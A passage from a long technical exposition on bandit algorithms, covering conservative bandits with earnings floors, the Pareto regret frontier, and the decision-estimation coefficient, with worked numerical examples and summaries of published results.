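where $m_i$ is the larger of $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_0-\Delta_i$. This penalty comes from counting the rounds on the existing strategy. The firm falls back on it only when the pessimistic total would be below the floor, so the number of such rounds depends on how far trials can pull that total down. An inferior strategy can't pull it down indefinitely, because UCB stops picking it after about $4L/\Delta_i^2$ trials. A strategy better than the floor pulls the total down only while its interval is wide. The penalty therefore grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. In the example above, lowering $\delta$ from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, as the firm might for a horizon a hundred times longer, raises the cost from 193 to about 226.

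The penalty has $\Delta_0$ as a factor, so it is zero if the existing strategy is the best one.

For the worst possible gaps, regret is of order $\sqrt{KTL} + KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$. UCB without a floor has the first term, and the floor adds the second. If an opponent may choose the new strategies' results round by round, the bound that Wu and colleagues prove on the penalty rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. They leave open whether the increase is due to a harder problem or a weak algorithm.

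### Why no algorithm avoids the penalty

The argument again compares two environments, one where the new strategy is worse than the existing one by $\Delta$ and one where it is better by $\Delta$. Over $T$ rounds the floor lets the firm lose at most $\alpha\mu_0T$ in the first environment, so it can try the new strategy at most about $\alpha\mu_0T/\Delta$ times. Telling the environments apart takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ trials. If $\Delta$ is smaller than about $1/(\alpha\mu_0T)$, the floor doesn't allow that many trials, so the firm must stay mostly with the existing strategy in both environments. In the second environment it then loses about $\Delta T$, which is of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ when $\Delta$ is close to that threshold.

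With the constants worked out, every algorithm that keeps the floor on average has a worst-case regret of at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{K}{51.5\,\alpha\mu_0},\;\frac{\sqrt{KT}}{7.2}\right\},$$

provided that $\mu_0$ is not too close to 0 or 1. With one new strategy, a million rounds and $\mu_0 = 0.5$, the second figure is 139. The first is only 0.4 for a 10 percent floor, but 388 for a floor of 0.01 percent. So in the worst case a floor of the kind Zonlex wants adds almost nothing to the regret that any learner faces, and only an extremely strict one dominates it.

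The proof uses the floor only in the last round, so a firm that cared only about its final total would get no better worst-case guarantee. It would usually do better in practice, though, because it could experiment early.

### Saving first and experimenting later

The obvious alternative, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to use the existing strategy until the budget can cover any loss from experimenting, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm. If the ordinary algorithm's regret never exceeds $R$, the firm must first use the existing strategy for $R/(\alpha\mu_0)$ rounds. With the 10 percent floor, that is 20 rounds for each unit of $R$. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to it.

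They compare the algorithms in simulations where the existing strategy has an average reward of 0.5, one strategy is better at 0.6 and three are worse at 0.4. Each point averages about 4,000 runs. Always using the existing strategy would give a regret of 0.1 a round, or 1,000 over the 10,000 rounds of the first simulation. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0, the regret of Conservative UCB rises above that of ordinary UCB. With $\alpha$ fixed at 10 percent, its regret approaches that of ordinary UCB as the horizon grows. A version that has to learn $\mu_0$ does only slightly worse. BudgetFirst's long saving phase increases its regret. If the constant in its regret guarantee is 1, it would need about 13,500 rounds of saving at $\alpha$ of 10 percent, which is longer than the first simulation.

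BudgetFirst turns out to be better than this analysis suggests. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the firm doesn't need to save for the whole horizon. Suppose that an ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $C\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds of experimenting. The best strategy earns $\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0$ a round more than the floor requires, so the total shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most

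$$C\sqrt{t} - (\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)\,t \;\le\; \frac{C^2}{4(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain the horizon. With $C = 10$, $\alpha\mu_0 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_0 = 0.1$, the shortfall peaks at 167 after about 1,100 rounds of experimenting. Saving that much takes 3,333 rounds. Over a horizon of a million rounds, the older analysis would have required 200,000 rounds of saving, because it was based on covering a regret of 10,000 and ignored the surplus from learning.

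The same calculation sharpens the penalty for ordinary bandits from order $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to

$$\frac{K\,\Delta_0}{\alpha\mu_0\,(\alpha\mu_0+\Delta_0)}.$$

With the 10 percent floor, this is two thirds of the old figure if the existing strategy is 0.1 below the best, and one sixth if it is 0.01 below. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. They use a reduction that turns any lower bound for a learning problem without a floor into one for the same problem with a floor, so it also covers problems with many steps of planning.

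Saving first is thus as good as any method, up to logarithmic factors, for a firm that knows $\mu_0$ and $\Delta_0$. Few firms will know $\Delta_0$, since they would need to know how good the best new strategy is before trying it. A firm without $\Delta_0$ can use the pessimistic test instead and get a bound of the same order.

### Customers who differ

The best web page may depend on who is looking. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe each choice by a list of features and assume that mean earnings are a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights. One trial then gives evidence about many other choices. The firm makes a trial only if its earnings would stay at or above the floor even under the worst weights that still fit the data. The regret added by the floor now does not grow with the horizon.

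They also warn that long experience with the existing strategy may reveal little about the weights, even though it shows accurately what that strategy earns, because the strategy has only ever used some combinations of features. The baker's sales book has the same limitation, since its years of data fit several environments equally well.

In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) replace the weighted sum with a neural network that predicts the cost of each choice. They count costs instead of earnings, so the firm's total cost must stay below $1+\alpha$ times that of the existing strategy. In each round the algorithm draws a candidate at random, giving smaller probabilities to choices with higher predicted costs. A parameter controls how sharply the probabilities fall. With four choices and this parameter set to 100, a choice predicted to cost 0.1 more than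 the cheapest has a 7 percent chance of being drawn, and one predicted to cost 0.5 more has a 2 percent chance.

The safety test then adds up the predicted costs of past experiments and of the candidate, the known costs of rounds on the existing strategy, and a margin for prediction error. If the sum is within the limit, the firm tries the candidate. The margin in the theorem is large, at least 371 after 100 experiments at 95 percent confidence. If the existing strategy costs 0.9 a round and the candidates' predicted costs are no lower, a 10 percent allowance takes about 4,100 rounds to cover that margin.

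They tested two versions on six public classification datasets over 5,000 rounds. A wrong label incurred a loss of 1, the right one a loss of 0.01, and the existing strategy always gave the same label. Both versions had lower regret than the linear method of Kazerouni and colleagues. They also stayed within the limit, which the same algorithms sometimes broke without the safety test. The existing strategy was weak, though. With ten equally common labels, its loss is about 0.9 a round, the same as random guessing, so experiments add little loss relative to it. Staying within the limit is much harder for a firm whose engineers have tuned a page for years.

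The same pattern appears when the learner sees only which of two items a customer prefers. In the 10,000-round simulations in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the floor added the most regret when $\alpha$ was small and there were many items. When $\alpha$ was at least 5 percent, or there were only ten items, one of the two algorithms with a floor did at least as well as its unconstrained counterpart.

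### Uncertain baselines and stricter floors

Sometimes the firm doesn't know exactly what its existing strategy earns on average. Conservative UCB can put an interval around that mean too, which raises the main constant in the penalty only from 6 to 7. Cheng (2026) notes in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that treating the two intervals separately may count the same error twice. Suppose a holiday may have raised sales by 0.05, whichever page the firm showed. This adds no uncertainty to the difference between the pages, because any effect was the same for both. But each page's mean is uncertain by 0.05, so comparing the worst case for one with the best case for the other would suggest that the difference is uncertain by 0.1. In Cheng's experiments, estimating the difference directly led to far fewer returns to the existing strategy.

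A stricter floor applies to each round separately. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) studies this version, in which a firm can't use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset losses from a later trial. In the example with means of 0.4 or 0.6, a full round on the new strategy could average only 0.4, which would break a floor of 0.45. The firm can still learn by using both strategies within a round. If it shows the new page to half of its visitors, it earns at least 0.45 on average. If the floor allows only a 1 percent loss, it can show the new page to one visitor in twenty.

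### Almost no regret if the existing strategy is best

A firm might instead want its total regret to be tiny in every environment where the existing strategy is best, and accept more regret elsewhere. Lattimore (2015) works out how much more regret the firm must accept in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*.

Let $R_1$ be the largest regret a policy has when the existing strategy is best, and $R_2$ the largest it has when the new one is. Take the same two environments as before, with the new strategy worse or better by $\Delta$ and noise of standard deviation 1. In the first, each trial costs $\Delta$, so the policy can make at most $R_1/\Delta$ trials on average. At $2\Delta^2$ of KL divergence per trial, that is $2\Delta R_1$ in total. Applying the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality to each of the $T$ rounds, as in the previous section, gives

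$$R_1+R_2 \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta T}{2}\,e^{-2\Delta R_1}.$$

The choice $\Delta = 1/(2R_1)$ makes the right-hand side largest, and then

$$R_1+R_2 \;\ge\; \frac{T}{4e\,R_1} \;\approx\; \frac{T}{10.9\,R_1}.$$

Lattimore's own proof uses Pinsker's inequality to compare the same two environments. Either way, the product of the two regrets must be at least of order $T$, so dividing $R_1$ by ten multiplies the smallest possible $R_2$ by about ten.

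A simple rule comes within a factor of about two of this bound when the firm knows what the existing strategy earns. The firm uses the new strategy from the start and drops it permanently once it has earned $b$ less than the existing strategy would have. If the new strategy is worse by $\Delta$ a round, the loss grows at that rate until it reaches $b$, so regret is about $b$ for any gap. If the new strategy is better by $\Delta$, the chance that its shortfall ever reaches $b$ is at most $e^{-2\Delta b}$, and dropping it then loses at most $\Delta T$. Expected regret in this case is therefore at most $\Delta Te^{-2\Delta b}$, which is never more than $T/(2eb)$, or about $T/(5.4\,b)$.

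For a million rounds, the figures are:

| Regret if the existing strategy is best | Regret otherwise, by the rule that the two multiply to $T$ | Regret otherwise, with the loss limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | at most 184 |
| 100 | 10,000 | at most 1,839 |
| 10 | 100,000 | at most 18,394 |

The middle column shows the order of magnitude and leaves out constants. The lower bound implies that no policy can guarantee less than about 820 in the second-to-last row or about 9,190 in the last row.

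A protected regret of 1,000 gives no real protection, since it equals $\sqrt{T}$, and an even-handed policy has regret of that order anyway. With a loss limit of 429, the firm's regret is at most about 429 in both kinds of environment. Lowering the limit to 10 raises the maximum regret when the new strategy is better from about 429 to more than 18,000. This worst case occurs when the new strategy is better by 0.05, and the firm drops it by mistake about 37 percent of the time. If the protected regret stays at 10 as the horizon grows, the maximum regret when the new strategy is better grows in proportion to $T$, so the firm never learns enough in the worst environment.

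With more than two strategies, the frontier up to constant factors consists of the sets of worst-case regrets $B_1,\dots,B_K$ that satisfy

$$B_i \;\ge\; \sum_{j\neq i}\frac{T}{B_j}$$

for every strategy $i$, with no slack to spare. If $B_1$ is the smallest, some other strategy must have a worst-case regret of at least $(K-1)T/B_1$. A firm can favour one strategy this way, but it then has little freedom in how it treats the others.

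Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, reaches the frontier by giving each strategy a handicap. It works like UCB but subtracts $B_i/T$ from the optimistic estimate of strategy $i$. With a million rounds and targets of 100 and 10,000, it subtracts 0.0001 from the existing strategy's estimate and 0.01 from the new one's. In a simulation with 5,000 rounds and two arms, the handicap lowered regret when the favoured arm was better and raised it significantly when the other arm was better. With ten arms, it lowered regret when one of the two most favoured arms was best and raised it otherwise.

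The product law also applies to problems without an existing strategy. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, study a learner who sees some extra information after each action and hopes that earnings depend on the action only through that information. If so, it can learn much faster. They prove that the regret when this condition holds, multiplied by the regret when it doesn't, must be at least of the order of the number of actions times $T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 100 actions, 4 possible values of the extra information and a million rounds, the best regret when the condition holds is about 2,000. A learner who achieves this must accept a regret of about 50,000 when the condition fails, compared with about 10,000 for an ordinary algorithm.

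### When the firm can watch without trying

An investor can see what a share would have returned without buying it. When a decision maker can see the results of every option in every round like this, protection against falling far below the existing strategy adds little regret.

Suppose the firm sees what the new strategy would have earned in each of the million rounds, and uses it only in rounds when its results so far total at least 1,200 more than those of the existing strategy. If the existing strategy is better, the new one rarely gets that far ahead, and regret is at most about 10 for any gap. If the new strategy is better, the firm waits longer than it should before using it, but regret is still at most about 1,350. The worst-case regrets under each kind of observation are, in round figures:

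| | Even treatment | Protected regret of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees both results in every round | 265 in both cases | 10, or 1,350 if the new strategy is better |
| Sees only the result of its own choice | 429 in both cases | 10, or 18,400 if the new strategy is better |

Protection multiplies the other regret by 5 in the first row and by 43 in the second. The difference between the rows grows with the horizon. For 100 million rounds, the bottom right figure rises to 1.8 million and the one above it to about 20,000.

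The missing observations matter because, without them, a limit on regret also limits how much the firm can learn. With a gap of 0.01 and a protected regret of 10, a firm that learns only by trying can run 1,000 trials in the environment where the new strategy is worse. These add 0.2 to the KL divergence, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between the two environments is at most 0.32. A firm that sees both results gets a million observations without having to try the new strategy. The divergence is then 200, and the firm has practically no chance of confusing the two environments.

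Even here, protection means accepting some additional worst-case regret. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) describes earlier research which found that a policy whose worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ must sometimes lose about $\sqrt{T}$ against a plain average of the options, even when every option's results are visible.

### An existing strategy that already experiments

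*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an apparent exception to the frontier. It compares the learner with an existing strategy that picks actions at random, each with probability at least $\delta$. The algorithm receives only the results of its own actions, yet its expected total loss exceeds that strategy's by at most 1 over any number of rounds. Its regret against the best single action is at most of order $\sqrt{T}/\delta$, up to logarithms. The paper also proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$, so some dependence on $\delta$ is unavoidable.

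A player can gather the evidence while playing the safe mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, that mixture plays each move a third of the time, so the player sees how all three do against this opponent. The algorithm gives most of its weight to the safe mixture and a little to a learning policy, and doubles the learning policy's share whenever it estimates that the mixture is far behind the best action. In simulated games of a three-card version of poker, the safe strategy never lost but won less than it could have against weak opponents. An ordinary learning algorithm lost money at first and then exploited them. The combined algorithm avoided losses and, after a slow start, exploited them almost as well as possible.

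This helps the firm less than it appears to. If the firm already shows an alternative page to 1 percent of visitors, the regret of at most 1 is measured against that practice, including its trials. If the alternative is worse by 0.1, the practice loses 1,000 over a million rounds compared with never showing it. The regret figure excludes this loss, which the firm was already incurring to gather evidence.

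Hu and colleagues have since weakened the condition on the mixture. When a choice combines several parts, as a delivery route combines roads, the existing strategy must use every road now and then, but it need not use every route. The regret against the existing strategy then grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, and the algorithm does not need the horizon in advance. In the simplest case, with one part per choice and each part used at least 10 percent of the time, their bound on this regret is 56 over a million rounds. If the existing strategy never uses some part, keeping the regret against it logarithmic can force a regret of order $T/\ln T$ against the best choice, which is almost as bad as not learning.

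### A moving floor or a fixed loss

The floor and the protected regret both limit how far the firm can fall behind its existing strategy, but only the floor's limit grows as the rounds pass. With $\mu_0 = 0.5$, a 10 percent floor lets the firm fall 1 behind in the first 20 rounds and 50,000 behind in a million. A protected regret of 10 lets it earn nothing in the first 20 rounds, but then it can fall no further behind over the remaining 999,980. This is why Unbalanced MOSS broke the floor in the early rounds of Wu and colleagues' simulations even though it did well on average regret.

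The floor adds little regret because the total loss it allows grows with time, while for a fixed gap between the strategies, the number of trials needed to tell which is better grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. The firm can therefore eventually run enough trials. Under a fixed limit on regret, if the gap is small enough, the firm reaches the limit before it can tell which strategy is better, and waiting doesn't help. The firm also doesn't use up all the loss the floor allows. If the new strategy is worse by 0.1, the regret bound for Conservative UCB over a million rounds is about 4,400, with $\delta$ at 1 in a million.

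A cautious decision maker should usually want the floor. Most reasons for caution, such as wages, rent or a manager who will cancel the project after a bad quarter, concern how far earnings drop at a given time. They don't concern whether the total after years of trading is 10 or 400 below its possible maximum. The very small protected regret suits someone who is already almost certain that the existing strategy is best. Suppose the firm gives this a probability $q$ and uses the loss limit $b$. Against the worst gap in each case, its average regret over a million rounds is about

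$$q\,b + (1-q)\,\frac{184{,}000}{b}.$$

The best limit is 143 if the firm is 90 percent sure of its existing strategy and 43 if it is 99 percent sure. A limit of 10 makes sense only at odds of about 1,840 to 1, and a firm that sure has little reason to test new strategies.

The floor applies to mean earnings, but a firm pays its bills from actual earnings. If the noise in each round has a standard deviation of 1, the existing strategy earns 50 on average over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 10. Actual revenue therefore falls below the floor of 45 about 31 percent of the time, even if the firm tries nothing new. Zonlex has thousands of visitors a day, so the noise in their clicks averages out quickly. A small shop would need a cash reserve as well, and no budget of this kind protects a firm from a single trial whose loss it can never recover from.

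## Computing the mixture round by round

A learner facing an unfamiliar problem may have no ready-made rule such as Thompson sampling. It must then choose the next round's weights given its best guess at the environment, based on the results so far, and a set of rival environments that could be true instead. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) treats this choice as a game and uses the game's value to bound the regret of every possible policy.

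### Regret minus information

The learner picks a probability for each available decision, which may be an arm or a whole policy for a longer task. An opponent sees these probabilities and picks the true environment. The score is the learner's average regret minus $\gamma$ times the information that the decisions yield. Information here means how far the results would differ, on average, from what the guess predicts. The learner wants a low score and the opponent a high one. The *Decision-Estimation Coefficient* is the score when both play as well as they can:

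$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\hat M) = \min_p \max_M \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M) - f^M(\pi) - \gamma\, D^2\big(M(\pi),\hat M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat M$ is the guess, $p$ the learner's weights, $f^M(\pi)$ the mean earnings of decision $\pi$ in environment $M$, and $\pi_M$ the best decision there. $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_x(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)})^2$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

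The opponent gains little by choosing an environment that the learner's decisions would reveal. The dangerous environments are those where following the learner's guess loses a lot but produces the results expected if the guess were right. The learner can guard against them only by putting weight on decisions whose results would differ between those environments and the guessed one.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, solve the game for ordinary arms. They let each true mean be any number and measure information by the squared difference between the true and estimated means. Suppose the estimates are 0.6 for arm A and 0.5 for arm B, and $\gamma$ is 50. The opponent's best replies are then:

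| Weight on arm B | True means the opponent picks (A, B) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59, as high as possible | No limit |
| 1 percent | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.396 |
| 2 percent | 0.59, 0.99 | 0.147 |
| 4.75 percent | 0.59, 0.70 or 0.60, 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 9 percent | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.009 |
| 50 percent | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.055 |

A learner who never pulls arm B cannot discover that it is better. The score is then about 0.4, even if no mean can exceed 1. Putting a little weight on arm B limits the opponent, because a mean far from 0.5 would show up in the results. At 4.75 percent, the opponent does equally well by making arm B better or slightly worse than the estimate. Above 4.75 percent, the extra protection is worth less than what the learner loses when the estimate is right.

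### Inverse gap weighting

A simple formula gives weights of this kind. Let $\hat f(a)$ be the estimated mean of arm $a$ and $\hat f_{\max}$ the highest estimate. *Inverse gap weighting* pulls arm $a$ with probability

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 2\gamma\,\big(\hat f_{\max} - \hat f(a)\big)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, $2\gamma$ times the estimated gap is 10, so $1/\lambda + 1/(\lambda+10) = 1$. This gives $\lambda \approx 1.1$ and weights of about 0.91 and 0.09.

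These are not quite the best weights in the table. Foster and Rakhlin prove that the exact solution of the game uses the same formula with $2\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$, which gives 0.95 and 0.05. With $A$ arms the score is then $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$, whatever the estimates are. The version with $\gamma$ has a slightly weaker guarantee, but the two behave alike as $\gamma$ changes. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, it gives:

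| $\gamma$ | Weight on arm B | Regret per round if the estimates are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.05 |
| 5 | 38 percent | 0.038 |
| 50 | 9 percent | 0.009 |
| 500 | 1 percent | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.0001 |

At $\gamma = 0$, information has no value and the formula splits the weight evenly. As $\gamma$ grows, a smaller weight on arm B deters the opponent, so nearly all the weight moves to arm A. If the two estimates were equal, the split would be even at every $\gamma$.

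The weight on an arm is roughly inversely proportional to its estimated gap, so each arm that looks worse adds at most $1/(2\gamma)$ to regret per round, however large that gap is. The older $\varepsilon$-greedy method gives every arm the same small share of exploratory pulls, even clearly bad ones. Its regret guarantee grows as $T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{T}$ for inverse gap weighting. Deb and colleagues used a rule of this kind in their bandit with an earnings floor, and Foster and Rakhlin list Uber and Expedia among the companies that have deployed it.

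The Bayesian objection to mixing applies here too. Suppose the opponent draws the environment by lottery, with a 95 percent chance that the arms' means are about 0.60 and 0.49 and a 5 percent chance that they are about 0.59 and 0.70. The average means are then exactly the learner's estimates, and both arms have a score of 0.005. A Bayesian who believed those odds would value information but would not need to randomise, because the arms score the same. Foster, Kakade and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many decisions and earnings are bounded, the game has the same value when the opponent must announce such a lottery first. A learner needs to mix only if it wants protection against every environment at once.

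### What a fallback is worth when information counts

The same game shows when a safe fallback should get weight. In the earlier problem, each gamble earns 1 in one environment and loses 3 in the other, while the fallback always earns 0. The outcomes are certain, so trying either gamble once identifies the environment, while the fallback reveals nothing. Suppose the learner guesses environment 1.

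For $\gamma$ below 1, the best mixture puts all its weight on the fallback and scores 1. Above 1, the fallback gets no weight. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the learner takes Gamble 1 with probability 7/8 and Gamble 2 with probability 1/8. The score is 4 × 1/8, or 0.5, in environment 1, and 4 × 7/8 − 1.5 × 2, also 0.5, in environment 2. From $\gamma = 2$ upwards, the learner follows the guess, because one mistake would reveal the true environment. A longer horizon justifies a higher $\gamma$, since the learner has more rounds to use what a trial reveals, but raising $\gamma$ for this reason would be reckless if a loss of 3 could end the game.

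It can also make sense to put weight on decisions that are never best. Foster and Rakhlin describe a problem that one can picture as 1,024 web pages and ten surveys. Each survey earns 0 or −1 on average, depending on one binary digit of the best page's number. A firm that runs each survey a few times can work out which page is best. UCB and Thompson sampling never run the surveys, because no survey is best in any environment, so they have to search through the pages. Ignoring constants, their regret over 10,000 rounds can reach about 3,200, compared with about 70 for a strategy that uses the surveys.

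Surveys get weight in the game because they can show that a different page is best. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1,000 and the firm gives each survey 0.2 percent of the weight, 2 percent in total, and the rest to the page it thinks is best. Earnings are between −1 and 1, so regret in any round is at most 2. If the firm has the right page, the surveys add at most 0.04 to average regret. If another page is best, its number differs in at least one digit, and the survey for that digit yields information of at least 0.002. Multiplied by $\gamma$, this is at least 2, which is enough to cancel the largest possible regret. The score is therefore at most 0.04 in every environment.

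At the other extreme, a learner who sees what every arm would have earned can put all the weight on the guess, because the results reveal any rival whichever arm the learner plays. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that the coefficient is then of order $1/\gamma$ for any number of arms.

### When no decision is informative

Now suppose the results of the two gambles stay hidden until the last round. No decision yields information, so the term with $\gamma$ disappears and the learner faces the single-choice problem in every round. The learner keeps all the weight on the fallback however large $\gamma$ is, the coefficient stays at 1, and regret is 1 per round.

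Information can also be too thinly spread to help. Imagine a thousand arms, one of which may pay 1 every time while the rest pay nothing, and a learner whose guess is that none of them pays. Whatever the weights, some arm gets at most a thousandth of the total, and the opponent can put the prize there. Even weights are best, and the score is

$$1 - \frac{1+2\gamma}{1000},$$

which is still about 0.9 at $\gamma = 50$ and reaches zero only near $\gamma = 500$. With infinitely many arms it never falls.

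If the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of $1/\gamma$, and estimating the environment is not too hard, then learning is possible in the long run, in the sense that some policy has regret that grows more slowly than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1. No policy can achieve this if the coefficient falls more slowly than every such power. Foster, Kakade and colleagues first proved this for sets of environments that contain every average of their members, and later work removed that condition.

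### From one round to total regret

The policy that follows from the game, *Estimation-to-Decisions*, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the environment from all the results so far.
2. Solve the game with this estimate as the guess.
3. Draw a decision from the resulting weights.
4. Add the result to the data.

The true environment is always among the opponent's options. In each round, regret minus $\gamma$ times the information therefore cannot exceed the coefficient. Adding up the rounds gives

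$$\text{regret} \;\le\; T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma + \gamma\,\mathrm{Est},$$

where $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ is now the largest value of the coefficient for any guess the estimator may produce, and Est is the total error of the estimates on the decisions that the policy takes. The estimates may be far off for decisions that the policy never takes, because the game has already allowed for such errors.

With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a total squared error of 1, the best $\gamma$ is 50, and regret is at most 10,000 × 0.005 + 50 × 1 = 100. The bound rises to 505 at $\gamma = 5$, where the learner explores too much, and at $\gamma = 500$, where it explores too little. The total error may well be larger than 1, because with a noise standard deviation of 1, a sample average has a squared error of roughly $1/n$ after $n$ pulls, so the errors for two arms could add up to about 18. The best bound is then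 about 430, far above the lower bound of about 18 in the earlier section on two arms.

The game also gives a lower bound on the regret of any policy, even one that never solves the game. If the policy runs in the environment that the guess describes, its weights averaged over all rounds are a possible move for the learner. The opponent can therefore reply with an environment where those weights have regret of at least the coefficient plus $\gamma$ times the information. If the information over all $T$ rounds is small, the policy must behave similarly in both environments, so its regret in the opponent's environment is about $T$ times the coefficient. This extends the earlier argument, which multiplied pulls by divergence, from single arms to any kind of decision.

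### The gap between the bounds

The lower and upper bounds of 2021 did not quite match. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) closes two of the three gaps by replacing the penalty weight $\gamma$ with a strict limit on information. The opponent may now pick only environments where the learner's decisions would yield at most $\varepsilon^2$ information on average, and the score is the regret alone.

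One gap arose because the 2021 lower bound had to exclude alternative environments whose best decision earned much more than was possible under the guessed environment. That bound also held only with moderate probability, and a version for average regret restricted the alternatives even more tightly. With the strict limit, the bound holds for average regret without these restrictions. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, the evidence over the whole horizon is too weak to separate a well-chosen pair of environments, so any policy has a substantial probability of confusing them.

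Another gap between the upper and lower bounds came from estimates that match no possible environment. If a coin lands heads either 40 or 60 percent of the time, an undecided learner estimates 50 percent, which matches neither possibility. The upper bound allowed for these estimates but the lower bound did not, and for some sets of environments this made the gap arbitrarily large. Foster, Golowich and Han prove a lower bound that includes such estimates. For the related problem of making one good final choice, they use the impossible estimate as a midpoint, because two possible environments that are each hard to distinguish from it are also hard to distinguish from each other.

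The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds comes from the estimation error, Est. Ignoring logarithms of the horizon $T$, the lower bound is $T$ times the new coefficient at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1/T}$, and the upper bound is the same expression at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathrm{Est}/T}$. For a million possible environments, Est is at most about $\ln(10^6)$, or 13.8, so the bounds differ by a factor of about 3.7 in problems where regret grows with the square root of the horizon.

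Which bound is correct depends on the problem. For $A$ separate arms, the lower bound of order $\sqrt{AT}$ is correct, and the upper bound from the 2021 theory is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln A}$. When the arms are points in a $d$-dimensional ball and mean earnings are a weighted sum of the coordinates, the upper bound of order $d\sqrt{T}$ is correct, and the lower bound is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. A single coefficient therefore cannot give the exact regret in both problems.

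Later work has added other measures. According to *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025), research in 2024 introduced a measure of estimation difficulty that fully determines which bandit problems are learnable. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) gives another test, which uses the probability that regret exceeds a threshold instead of average regret. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* lets the learner estimate only which group of environments contains the true one. Larger groups make estimation easier but may hide differences that matter for the decision. Even so, *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) describes the exact trade-off as largely unsolved.

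Other refinements make the weights easier to compute. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) studies learners who see some signal instead of their earnings. It gives an inverse-gap-weighting formula for games in which the signals allow good comparisons between competing actions, and an $\varepsilon$-greedy formula for games in which the learner must take other actions to make those comparisons.

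### Environments that can never be pinned down

All these results assume that the true environment is on the learner's list. This is hard to believe for a car in traffic, because physics predicts the cars' movement fairly well, but no list of probability distributions covers what every driver might do. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) therefore lets a model assign each action a convex set of distributions instead of a single one. In each round, the actual distribution can be any member of the set and can depend on the learner's past actions. In the earlier cases of partial identification, by contrast, the unknown effect was a fixed number within a range.

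Such a model does not determine the best action's expected reward, so regret must be measured against a new benchmark. Appel and Kosoy use the model's maximin value, which is the highest expected reward that an action can guarantee under the model. Regret is $T$ times this value minus the learner's expected total reward over $T$ rounds, in the worst environment that fits the model.

Suppose that in one model of a town, rye brings in an average that can vary between 70 and 100 dollars a day, and rolls always bring in 55. The guarantee is 70 dollars, from rye. A baker who sells rye and averages 90 dollars has a regret of −20 dollars a day against this model. If this model is true, so is a looser one with a range of 40 to 100 dollars for rye, but its guarantee is only 55 dollars, from rolls. A learner with low regret against every model on the list must earn about as much as the highest guarantee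 among the true models. The method is cautious within each model, but unlike plain maximin, it uses evidence to find out which guarantees hold.

The game changes in three ways. First, the distance between the learner's belief and a rival model becomes one-sided, and is zero whenever the belief lies inside the rival's set. A belief that rye averages exactly 80 dollars lies inside the rival's range of 70 to 100, so no sales consistent with the belief could rule out the rival. Second, regret becomes the rival's guarantee minus what the belief predicts the learner will earn. A model that allows anything can never be ruled out, but it also guarantees almost nothing, so it creates no reason to hedge. Third, the limit on information becomes gradual, so a rival whose squared distance is twice the limit still counts, at half weight.

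Appel and Kosoy prove that, with this new coefficient $\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon$ and earnings between 0 and 1,

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2T\,\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits the total squared distance between the estimates and a true model, $\alpha$ limits how much the estimates overstate earnings in total, and $\delta$ is the chance that either limit fails. The bound requires both limits because an estimate can be consistent with a true model and still overstate earnings. For example, if a true model specifies only that an arm earns at least 0.7, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with it. If the arm always earns 0.8, a learner who keeps that estimate will overstate the arm's earnings by 0.1 in every round.

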